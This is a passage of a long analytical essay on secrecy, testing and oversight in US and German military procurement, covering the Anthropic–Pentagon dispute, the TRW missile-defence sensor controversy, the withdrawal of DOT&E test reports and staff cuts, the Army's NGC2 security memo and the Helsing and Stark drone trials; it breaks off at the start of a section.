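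The Pentagon had people who could have answered the engineering question, since it tests every version of Claude before use. Michael drew on none of those tests in his memorandum. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with the company. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments because of its expertise in AI. That may be true, and his office may well know more about AI than the intelligence office does. But Michael had a stake in the outcome, and he finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

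*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, a Just Security essay that predates the August ruling, proposes that courts defer to officials on which tools the military uses but apply more scrutiny when officials impose a penalty in the name of security. In penalty cases, judges would ask whether the record supports the stated danger and whether the measure fits it. Under this rule, the Pentagon could drop Claude immediately without proving anything about off-switches, but it would need evidence before telling other companies to stay away from Anthropic.

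One objection is that judges can easily misjudge military risks, and that wrongly dismissing a threat is worse than wrongly accepting one. If a judge dismisses a real threat of sabotage, soldiers may die. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed the finances of "a single private company" against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a war. The risk to soldiers is a strong reason to let the Pentagon remove a product at once, which Lin's order also allowed, but a much weaker reason to believe the Pentagon's technical claims afterwards, when there is time to check them.

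The rule also has a gap, because officials can present a penalty as a choice of tools. The D.C. Circuit case was partly about this problem, since the order keeps Claude out of military systems and also out of contractors' work on them. To tell a penalty from a choice of tools, a judge has to examine the officials' reasons and whether the facts support them. Officials sometimes cannot give their reasons in public because the evidence is classified, but that does not explain the thin record in this case, because the government filed all of it on the court's public docket.

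## How secrecy changes a dispute

The judges in the Anthropic cases worked from a public record, but in most disputes about a military AI system, one side holds evidence that the other is not allowed to see.

### What officials and companies withhold

Governments seldom publish a system's full test results, its training data, the conditions in which it fails, or the rules for using it, such as how many civilian deaths a commander may accept in one strike. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how often the system works. The training data and failure conditions would show whether a system that performs well on average does badly in some situations, and the rules would show what happens after the software makes a mistake.

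In the United States, officials classify information if its release could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. Text that paraphrases a classified report is also classified, through a process officials call derivative classification.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a looser category. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) defines it as unclassified government information that laws, regulations or policies allow or require officials to safeguard. The definition appears in a footnote explaining why parts of the inspector general's report are blacked out. *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes a former contractor who said the usual guidance was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI".

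The marking alone does not let the Pentagon refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials must also cite one of the law's exemptions, as an Arizona Daily Star editorial pointed out. In June 2026 the Department of Defense asked Congress for a new exemption covering information that would reveal vulnerabilities in its operations or programmes. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) opposed it. *DoD Again Presses for New FOIA Exemption* (Aftergood, 2021) reported that the Pentagon had made similar requests every year since 2015, some covering unclassified tactics and procedures, and that Congress had rejected them all.

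The same Act exempts companies' trade secrets and confidential business information. Commercial secrecy matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because developers of frontier models rarely show their training data even to customers. Anthropic, in turn, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so neither side can compare a model's training data with what officers asked it.

Governments can withdraw even public information about testing arrangements. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests, and within a week it removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

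### The case for secrecy

An enemy who knows which conditions make a system fail can create them. Suppose a recognition system finds 98% of vehicles in the open but only 18% of those under camouflage netting, and one test vehicle in ten was under netting. Its overall recall is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. An enemy who sees only the 90% learns very little, but one who sees the breakdown will put netting over everything, and recall will drop to 18%.

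This danger is greater for software than for soldiers. A trick that fools one sentry may not fool the next, but every copy of a neural network has the same weakness until its developers retrain it. Rules for use are just as easy to exploit. If an enemy learns that commanders may not strike a launcher with more than ten civilians nearby, it can place its launchers near larger groups.

A legislator deciding whether to pay for the system also needs the same breakdown, so publishing only the 90% figure would mislead the legislator even though it would protect the system.

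Secrecy also protects a system less as time passes, because an enemy can learn a lot about it without seeing any documents. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an online image classifier whose design they did not know. They sent it images, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and altered new images until the substitute mislabelled them. The original classifier then mislabelled 84% of the altered images. Nobody outside the Pentagon can send queries to Maven, but an army under attack can see which of its vehicles get hit. After some months of war, the enemy may know a system's weak points better than the legislators who fund it. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for specific weaknesses in systems that have not yet been used in combat.

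### Whether outsiders can judge

Officials who cannot show their evidence sometimes reply that critics without access are in no position to judge. The argument has three premises:

1. The evidence that would decide the matter is secret.
2. Nobody can judge the matter without that evidence.
3. The people who have the evidence judge it well.
4. So outsiders should accept their judgement.

The first premise is often only partly true, because video, wreckage and satellite images are hard to keep secret. For example, outsiders needed only television footage to show that the Army had overstated the Patriot's success.

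Whether outsiders need classified information to judge a claim about a military system depends on the claim. A balloon and a warhead follow the same path above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow the lighter one, so a physicist without clearance can see why a missile defence will struggle to tell them apart. But finding out how often a particular sensor succeeds requires data. Outsiders can infer much less about a neural network from published principles, so they depend more on classified information for AI than they did for missiles. They can partly make up for this by testing commercial models of the same kind.

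Sometimes an official is right, but the public has no way of knowing it because the evidence that would correct the critics is secret. President Eisenhower, for example, could not publicly cite the spy-plane photographs that undercut talk of a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

The argument also applies to favorable claims. If outsiders cannot judge a secret system, they have no more reason to believe an official who praises it than a critic who attacks it.

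The third premise is the weakest. People with access may see only part of the evidence, or a version of it prepared by an interested party. Both happened in a dispute over missile defence in the 1990s.

### The TRW sensor

The missile defence the United States was then developing relied on a kill vehicle, a small craft that would use infrared sensors to find an incoming warhead in space and ram it. Software had to pick the warhead out from the decoys around it. It extracted features from each object's infrared signal, compared them with the features engineers expected of a warhead and of each decoy, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The company TRW wrote this software for a kill vehicle that Boeing was developing in competition with Raytheon.

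GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) traces the dispute to Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer at TRW. The company hired her in September 1995, and she helped evaluate a planned addition to the software. In February 1996 she told TRW that the addition could not extract the key features of various objects an enemy might deploy, and demanded that the company inform its customer and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money. She later extended the suit to the basic software and to TRW's account of a flight test.

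In that June 1997 test, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and several decoys. TRW ran the recorded signals through its software on the ground and reported that the software had ranked the warhead first.

#### Two reviews with access

Two groups with access to the programme examined Schwartz's allegations for the government. Nichols Research, a contractor that already worked for the missile defence office, ran the software on simulated targets and supplied it in advance with the exact features those targets would display. Nichols found that the software met nearly all its requirements, and explained that the simulated threat was fairly simple. The Phase One Engineering Team, made up of scientists from federally funded research centres, had two months for its review. It used data from the flight and got essentially the same results as TRW, but it relied on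 signals that Boeing had already processed and on TRW's reference data for the features the targets were expected to display.

The Justice Department relied mainly on the two groups' reports when it decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's suit. GAO later concluded that neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim.

#### Postol's letter

Theodore Postol, who had challenged the Patriot figures, invited Schwartz to a workshop at MIT in April 2000. She gave him documents in which a Pentagon investigator had tried to black out the secrets. On 11 May Postol wrote to the White House chief of staff, John Podesta. He argued that the signals fluctuated so unpredictably that some objects were "essentially indistinguishable", and that officials and contractors had selected data to hide this (Boese 2000, *NMD Test Delayed Until July; Review to Start in June*). He also pointed out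 that later tests used two objects instead of the planned ten.

The White House referred the letter to the Pentagon, which classified it although copies were already circulating. CBS News quoted a spokesman as saying, "Just because it is made public doesn't mean it's declassified". On 21 June three security officials visited Postol's office unannounced with a classified letter setting out their concerns. He refused to read it because he believed he would then be unable to criticise the system in public. The Army had earlier tried to classify his work on the Patriot, according to *Critic Accuses Pentagon Of Trying To Silence Him* (Abel, 2000). Critics who read secret evidence may therefore lose the freedom to talk about it.

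Representative Edward Markey asked the auditors whether the Pentagon had used classification to silence Postol. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) found that officials had followed the rules. The documents contained classified material because the investigator had not sent his redactions for the required review. Postol told the auditors that by mid-May he thought someone might have released secrets by accident. This is good evidence that officials had a genuine reason to classify the letter. But the security office that reviewed the letter belonged to the organisation Postol was accusing, and the rules allowed that.

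Secrecy also made it harder for the Pentagon to answer Postol. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, head of the missile defence programme, told Congress that the system would cope with simple decoys, but was frustrated that he could not explain how because the details were classified. He called Postol's allegations irrelevant, since the Pentagon had chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle. Postol replied that the choice of sensor made little difference if the signals contained almost no information that could separate warheads from decoys. *Pentagon Defends NMD Plans Amid Growing Skepticism* (Boese, 2000) reports both positions, but a reader without the data could not tell which was right.

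#### What the auditors found

GAO published its main findings in February 2002. The missile defence office had taken nearly four months to hand over key documents. The auditors found that Boeing and TRW had told the project office by April 1998 about the test's main results and problems. The sensor had run hotter than intended and often detected targets that were not there. TRW had also used only about a third of the recorded signals to show that its software worked, and cut down the reference data to match. An early report nevertheless called the sensor's performance "excellent", a word GAO criticised as open to interpretation.

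Selecting part of the data can make poor software look good. A program that guessed at random among ten objects would rank the warhead first one time in ten. If an analyst tried it on three separate stretches of data and reported only the best result, it would appear to succeed 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The auditors did not find that TRW had done this. TRW told them the version of the software it used could not process the full set of signals.

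The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* summed up the outcome as a finding of no fraud, but GAO had examined the narrower question of whether the contractors had disclosed the results to the project office. Disclosure to that office did not mean that the software worked or that anyone more senior knew the results. The office's deputy manager said it had not passed on to the rest of the Pentagon what the contractors reported orally in August 1997.

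Subrata Ghoshroy (2005), GAO's lead technical analyst on the review, later wrote to one of the congressmen who had requested it that the agency had narrowed the question, which originally was whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up test data. He also argued that the August briefing, for which GAO found no documents, had probably never happened. These are one participant's allegations, and by his account GAO's inspector general found only minor problems, chiefly that the agency had not formally told the requesters about the change. But the published report does address the narrower question.

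The courts did not settle the matter either. The judge dismissed Schwartz's case after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a trial. The public evidence supports the complaint that TRW's reported success rested on selected data, but it does not show whether the software could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy.

Even less information was available in later disputes about missile defence. According to NCAC's *Pentagon Classifies Unfavorable Testimony* (2004), the Pentagon classified testimony that Philip Coyle had given Congress in September 2000 as director of DOT&E, including 50 recommendations for better testing. When the missile defence agency decided to classify information about its future intercept tests, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this would make official claims nearly impossible to check.

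### The removal of DOT&E's reports

Until 30 July 2026 the public could read DOT&E's annual reports, which describe how major weapons did in testing. That day the office removed the links to 25 years of them from its website, as POGO documented. Links to its oversight lists, which name the programmes it watches, also became harder to find. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the military issues to its personnel, other government staff and contractors after a background check. The director, Amy Henninger, ordered the change, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg.

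#### The legal duty

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, when sending Congress a classified or controlled report, to send an unrestricted version at the same time. Congress extended the requirement to controlled reports in 2022. In December 2021, the director's office had announced that it would produce a controlled version of its report alongside the public one, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021).

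Section 139 creates a duty to Congress, which the Pentagon could meet without publishing anything. The stronger objection rests on the second law POGO quotes, which requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website. That law exempts information the defence secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security, so the Pentagon may have a defence. Officials did not cite such a decision when they explained the removal to reporters.

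Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, noting that all the reports were unclassified and urging him to restore them (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). They gave him until 26 August to say what analysis had led to the removal and when the reports would return.

#### The Pentagon's explanation

The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The worry is reasonable because facts that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined, and a reader with a capable model can compare every mention of a radar's faults across 25 reports in minutes.

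The Pentagon's argument is a much better reason for editing future reports than for hiding old ones. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted the old reports has had years to copy them. The files also stayed on the Pentagon's site, and POGO could still open them on 17 August by typing in their addresses. So the removal mainly affected ordinary readers, who were less likely to know the addresses. The Pentagon could have tested its argument by giving a model the reports and asking weapons experts whether its output contained anything dangerous, but it has published no such test.

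Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was suspicious to weaken the testing office before asking for a huge increase in spending, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). His suspicion rests on the timing. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, gave a more direct explanation for an earlier removal of the reports from the internet. He told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Reporters could still get printed copies then, and Christie himself favoured putting the reports back online.

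POGO has archived the annual reports and every oversight list it could find, but a Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public. This matters for AI because Maven is becoming a formal programme, and if DOT&E oversees it, an independent judgement of it would normally appear in the annual report.

The text of Congress's annual defence bill printed on 8 December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a section on the "availability of annual reports" from DOT&E. The bill had not yet become law.

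### Remedies and their weaknesses

Several arrangements let someone other than the programme's own staff examine secret evidence, or give the public a version of it.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared independent panel | Outside scientists see secret data | The sponsor usually sets the question, supplies the data and controls publication |
| Closed briefing | Legislators can question officials | Officials choose the evidence, and legislators cannot check it with outside experts |
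| Legislative auditors | Investigators work for Congress, not the programme | The department can delay documents and restrict publication |
| Unclassified summary | Anyone can read it | Its writers can replace numbers with adjectives |

The best-known cleared panel is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. In a public report on AI in 2017, it warned the Pentagon that deep neural networks were immature in reliability, verification and other qualities that engineers expect of a weapon. A panel can evidently publish a useful general warning without showing an enemy how to defeat a particular system. But JASON depends on sponsors, and the Pentagon ended its main contract with the group in 2019. Members of the Phase One Engineering Team had clearances and expertise but not enough time or independent data. A panel is more useful if it can choose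 its own tests and obtain the raw records.

Closed briefings are quick, and they suit a case like Eisenhower's, where one secret photograph could disprove a claim. They work badly when the answer depends on how someone analysed a large body of data, because a legislator cannot rerun the analysis during a meeting. CBS News reported that under Hegseth, most Pentagon offices, though not the inspector general, also need approval before they communicate with Congress.

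Auditors have more time and can hire their own experts, as GAO did to study the overheated sensor, but the Pentagon can keep their findings from the public. In July 2026 it declared GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter to be controlled information, the first time in two decades of such reports, and the public saw only the title. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published the month before, criticises the cuts at DOT&E. Auditors can thus still publish unwelcome findings, but not reliably about a weapon's performance.

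Summaries are the easiest remedy to improve. Congress could require each one to state which version of the software was tested, how many trials were run, how many failed and whether any data were left out. A classified annex would describe the conditions in which the failures occurred. In the netting example, the public would see the 90% and the number of trials, and cleared legislators would also see the 18%. These requirements would also have made TRW report in August 1997 that it had used a third of the signals, which it did not put in writing until the following April.

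## How assessments are used in weapons buying

TRW reported that its software had picked out the warhead, but it based this claim on only a third of the recorded signals. Selective reporting is the last of several opportunities to steer an assessment. The others come earlier in a purchase, and people can use them without giving any false numbers.

### Ways of steering an assessment

Officials start by listing what a system has to do, and they judge products only against that list. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon made a model's "objectivity" a primary buying criterion. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the strategy also described responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Whether a model meets that requirement depends on its maker's usage policies and not on how dependable it is, so even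 a dependable model fails if its maker insists on a restriction, as Anthropic did.

Someone then chooses what to measure. In September 2025 the defence company Anduril described a live-fire exercise with its prototype of the US Army's new battlefield software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It said crews using the prototype fired howitzers "digitally in seconds", while crews with the older system struggled with delays. Speed is a reasonable thing to measure, but it does not show whether an enemy could read the crews' messages.

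Test conditions can also affect an assessment's result. In the 1980s the Army fired weapons at its Bradley troop carrier to study how well it protected the soldiers inside. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who worked on such tests for the defence secretary's office, wrote in *The Pentagon Wars* (1993) that the Army had filled the fuel tanks with water and used rockets weaker than Soviet ones. Army testers replied that a vehicle that burns out yields little data. That is a good reason to begin with water, but such tests are little help in estimating how many soldiers would survive in a Bradley carrying fuel. Congress required realistic live-fire tests in 1986.

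A buyer can also choose a supplier before a large-scale test. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer of NGC2 under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and moved its competitor Lockheed Martin into a supporting role, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). The Army had already held smaller trials, but the ten-day exercise with about 10,000 soldiers came a month later, in July. A bad result would have forced the Army to reverse a decision it had just announced.

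Finally, officials can waive an independent assessment or let it lapse. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that DOT&E dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list in 2025, including the Army's new rifle. The Army can still test the rifle, but it will be evaluating its own purchase without DOT&E's oversight.

These choices are often innocent, since somebody has to pick a measure and no trial can include everything. A choice made after the results are known deserves more suspicion, because people could have picked whatever made the system look best.

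### What US law requires

US law blocks some of these methods for the largest programmes. DOT&E's director must approve the plan for an operational test before it begins, so the programme office cannot choose easy conditions on its own. Selective reporting is also harder, because the director must afterwards report to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

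The law does less to ensure that test results come in time to affect the decision to buy, because it lets the Pentagon buy early batches before the operational test is complete, and those batches can add up. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of them, and cancelling the aircraft over a bad test result was no longer a realistic option.

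The restriction on full production applies to "major defense acquisition programs", which the law defines mainly by cost, and to others that the director designates. Congress has excluded two faster routes from the cost-based definition. The middle tier, created in 2015, is for prototypes and equipment that the services can field within about five years. The software pathway, which dates from a 2019 law, lets programmes release software in frequent small updates. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for buying software. Most military AI is software, so a large AI purchase may never reach the point where the law requires a completed operational test.

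Independent oversight of these programmes depends heavily on whether the director puts them on the list. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programmes, and its policy does not clearly require them to start with mature technology, according to MeriTalk. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain tests, though this is not evidence that any service has done so.

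Faster buying routes can have better testing rules than slower ones. GAO compared Pentagon policies with good practices in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, and found more of these practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapons. A software team that follows its rules could therefore test better than a team building a tank. But those rules are only Pentagon policy, so the department can change or waive them without asking Congress.

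### The cuts at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to reduce its workforce. He projected savings of $300 million a year. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The breakdown that GAO published in June 2026 covers 89 of the original posts and shows that the office later regained some:

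| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment has nearly recovered, but land warfare still has only about a quarter of its posts. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there were about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

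The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk that soldiers would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

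The evidence that the office is too small includes workload figures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a documented loss of data access. Staff also say it is too small, but they have an obvious reason to say so because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It will be hard to tell how many faults the smaller office misses, because missed faults won't be recorded.

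### The AI strategy and Memorandum 11

The January 2026 strategy applied the same preference for speed to AI. It set a 30-day target for adopting new frontier models and created the Barrier Removal Board, which may waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that do not come from a statute. The board cannot waive the statutory rule on full production, but it can waive Pentagon policy, which contains most of the rules for testing frontier models. On its face, this power would also cover the directive that calls for retesting autonomous weapons after they change.

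Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The strategy set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. The Pentagon missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August. The demonstrations would have given the strategy's supporters their best evidence.

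National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeated the 30-day target. One of its four pillars was assurance, which means that models should be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. Nobody in particular is therefore answerable if the assurance work isn't done, while an official who misses the 30-day target will be easy to identify.

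The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and monitoring. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

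The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. The Air Force complained that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data or algorithms, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts.

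GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI. The survey closed in August 2025, so these gaps predate the January strategy, which called for the department to move faster. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, logistics and other functions with one set of shared data. The Army signed a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril in July 2025, using a type of contract that avoids most procurement rules, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The $100 million agreement also included Palantir and Microsoft as partners. Anduril said that eight weeks later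 it had a prototype working in a battlefield test.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on the prototype's security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open any application and any data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

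Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

#### The replies

The memo became public in early October. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. This could well be true, since a month is long enough to add access controls and a log to a prototype. An outsider would need a second assessment to confirm it, and the Army has not published one.

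Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". This is compatible with everything in the memo, because the counted vulnerabilities were in outside companies' applications and the missing controls concerned the whole system. A soldier using NGC2 depends on the whole system, so the statement does more to protect Palantir's reputation than to answer Chiulli.

Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's superior, said that the Army's process had helped it triage the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, presented this as the Army having resolved the problems. That is more than Garciga claimed, because a mitigation reduces a risk but may not remove the flaw.

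Critics could overstate the memo too. The flaws were in an early prototype, and the counts of more than 200 are provisional because code-scanning tools raise many false alarms and someone has to check each one. The missing controls are the more serious finding because whether a user with no clearance could open a secret file doesn't depend on a count.

#### From prototype to fielding

In 2026 Army officials said that every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning afterwards. An officer told Axios that in a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). If these accounts are accurate, the Army can now see at least some of what Chiulli said it could not, but the evidence comes from officials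 who had invited reporters to watch the system.

The large trial took place at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in late July, and officials declared it a success on the day it ended. Soldiers liked the live map of their own forces and some of the AI tools. They also told DefenseScoop that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some troops cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

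The Army announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale". Patrick Ellis, the general whose division had tested it, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Both can be right if the Army rolls out the data layer first and holds back the radios and computers that failed in the heat, which is roughly what officials described. In August, GAO (2026) credited the Army with collecting user feedback but found that it had not taken important steps towards a full business case.

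Chiulli's memo seems to have influenced how the Army handled NGC2's security, but there is no sign that the memo affected the decision to buy the system. The Army signed the prototype agreement before the memo and made the much larger award nine months after it. This is common when an assessor can demand repairs but has no say over the contract.

### The German drone trials

In the German dispute over Helsing and Stark, by contrast, legislators changed the contracts but not the choice of companies. In early November 2025, days after Stark's Virtus had missed its targets in Kenya and Germany, the government was planning to give Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall about €300 million each for up to 12,000 drones in total, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). By the end of January the ministry had dropped Rheinmetall because it had failed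 to present a working demonstrator, but had kept Helsing and Stark. Bloomberg's sources now said that both remaining companies' drones had "performed well" in recent months, DroneXL (2026) relays.

#### The hit counts

| Drone and occasion | Result | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya, autumn 2025 | 0 hits in 2 launches | Unnamed observers |
| Virtus, Germany, October 2025 | 0 hits in 2 launches | Unnamed observers |
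| HX-2, Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Leak to the press |
| HX-2, Ukraine, 2025 | 5 hits in 14 missions | Leak to the press |
| "Recent tests", reported in early 2026 | Over 90% | Germany's chief of defence |

A source told Resilience Media that Stark brought four drones to Kenya and launched two, and that both missed "considerably" (*At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*). The Jerusalem Post reported that at the German trial a drone veered off course and came down among trees with its battery on fire, and that one observer called it "a disaster for Stark".

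Four misses are a small sample. A drone that hits half its targets would have about a 1 in 16 chance of missing four times in a row. The trials were strong evidence that Virtus could not yet hit 90% of its targets, but they could not show how well it would perform after several months of changes.

Stark defended the failures as part of its method. "We have crashed a hundred times," the company said in a statement quoted by The Spectator Australia. Crashing often is a sensible way to develop a cheap drone. But a company whose drones never improved could say the same, so the reply would have been more persuasive with another figure, such as how often the current version hits its target.

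Helsing had better results to cite. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that the drone flew 15 times in Kenya and that British soldiers carried out every launch but the first. This made the trial more like an operational test than a demonstration by company staff. According to Europarabct, Helsing says that written test reports document a hit rate at or close to 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

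Luck can hardly explain why the HX-2 did so much worse in Ukraine than on the range. Even if its true hit rate were 84%, the lowest that 17 hits in a row support, the chance of 5 or fewer hits in 14 would be less than 1 in 10,000. Something else must have differed, such as the version of the drone, the jamming, the crews' training or the rules for counting a mission. United24 Media describes the German army's published video as showing drones attacking a truck-sized target on a training range. The gap between the range and front-line results is the most useful fact in the dispute for a buyer, but each side usually quoted only one of the two numbers.

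Helsing answered the Ukrainian figures partly with evidence of demand. According to Militarnyi, the company said one unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after frontline tests, and more than six units had made requests. Soldiers who risk their lives to launch a drone have reason to care whether it works. But the German government pays for the drones, as DW notes, so a unit could reasonably ask for a mediocre one that costs it nothing.

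#### The parliament's decision

The contracts that reached the Bundestag's budget committee in February 2026 were initially worth €269 million for each company. With all options, Helsing's could grow to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). Stark had the worse public record, but its potential contract was nearly twice as large. The options allow the government to buy more but do not oblige it to.

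The committee capped each contract at €1 billion, which cut Stark's potential revenue by about two-thirds and Helsing's by about a third, unless parliament later approves more. It could do this without deciding whose hit counts were right. It also required both drones to pass qualification before series production, which moved the main test ahead of most of the spending. If a drone fails, the government will already have spent some money on it but will be able to stop spending more.

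### The argument for speed

Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, defended the rapid fielding of NGC2 by saying that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". Set out in full, the case for fielding first and testing later runs roughly like this:

1. Delay costs lives or military advantage.
2. Use reveals faults that tests miss.
3. Developers can fix those faults after fielding.
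4. So the military should field systems early and spend less time testing them beforehand.

#### Whether delay is costly

Delays in buying equipment can kill troops. In February 2005 Marine officers in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,000 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon began buying them in large numbers only in 2007, and in the meantime bombs kept killing troops in lighter vehicles. But the delay came from officials who doubted that the vehicles were worth the money, and operational testing had little to do with it. Michael Gilmore, who directed DOT&E from 2009 to 2017, argued from a review of late programmes that the faults found in tests held them up far more often than the tests themselves. He had an interest in defending his office, but the distinction is sound, because skipping a test does not fix the fault.

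Acquisition routes designed for speed can still be slow. GAO (2026) found that the Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers had no operational capability after three attempts to acquire it. With NGC2, the Army's own account undermines the claim that checking security first would have caused a long delay. The Army and its contractors said they dealt with the main flaws within about four weeks. If so, an earlier check would have delayed the prototype by about that long. If the flaws took much longer to fix, the reassuring statements of October 2025 were premature.

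Driscoll's premise is strongest in a war, when soldiers are already fighting with something worse. For an army at peace, the harm from delay depends on how soon a war comes and how far ahead its rivals are, and people dispute both.

#### What use reveals

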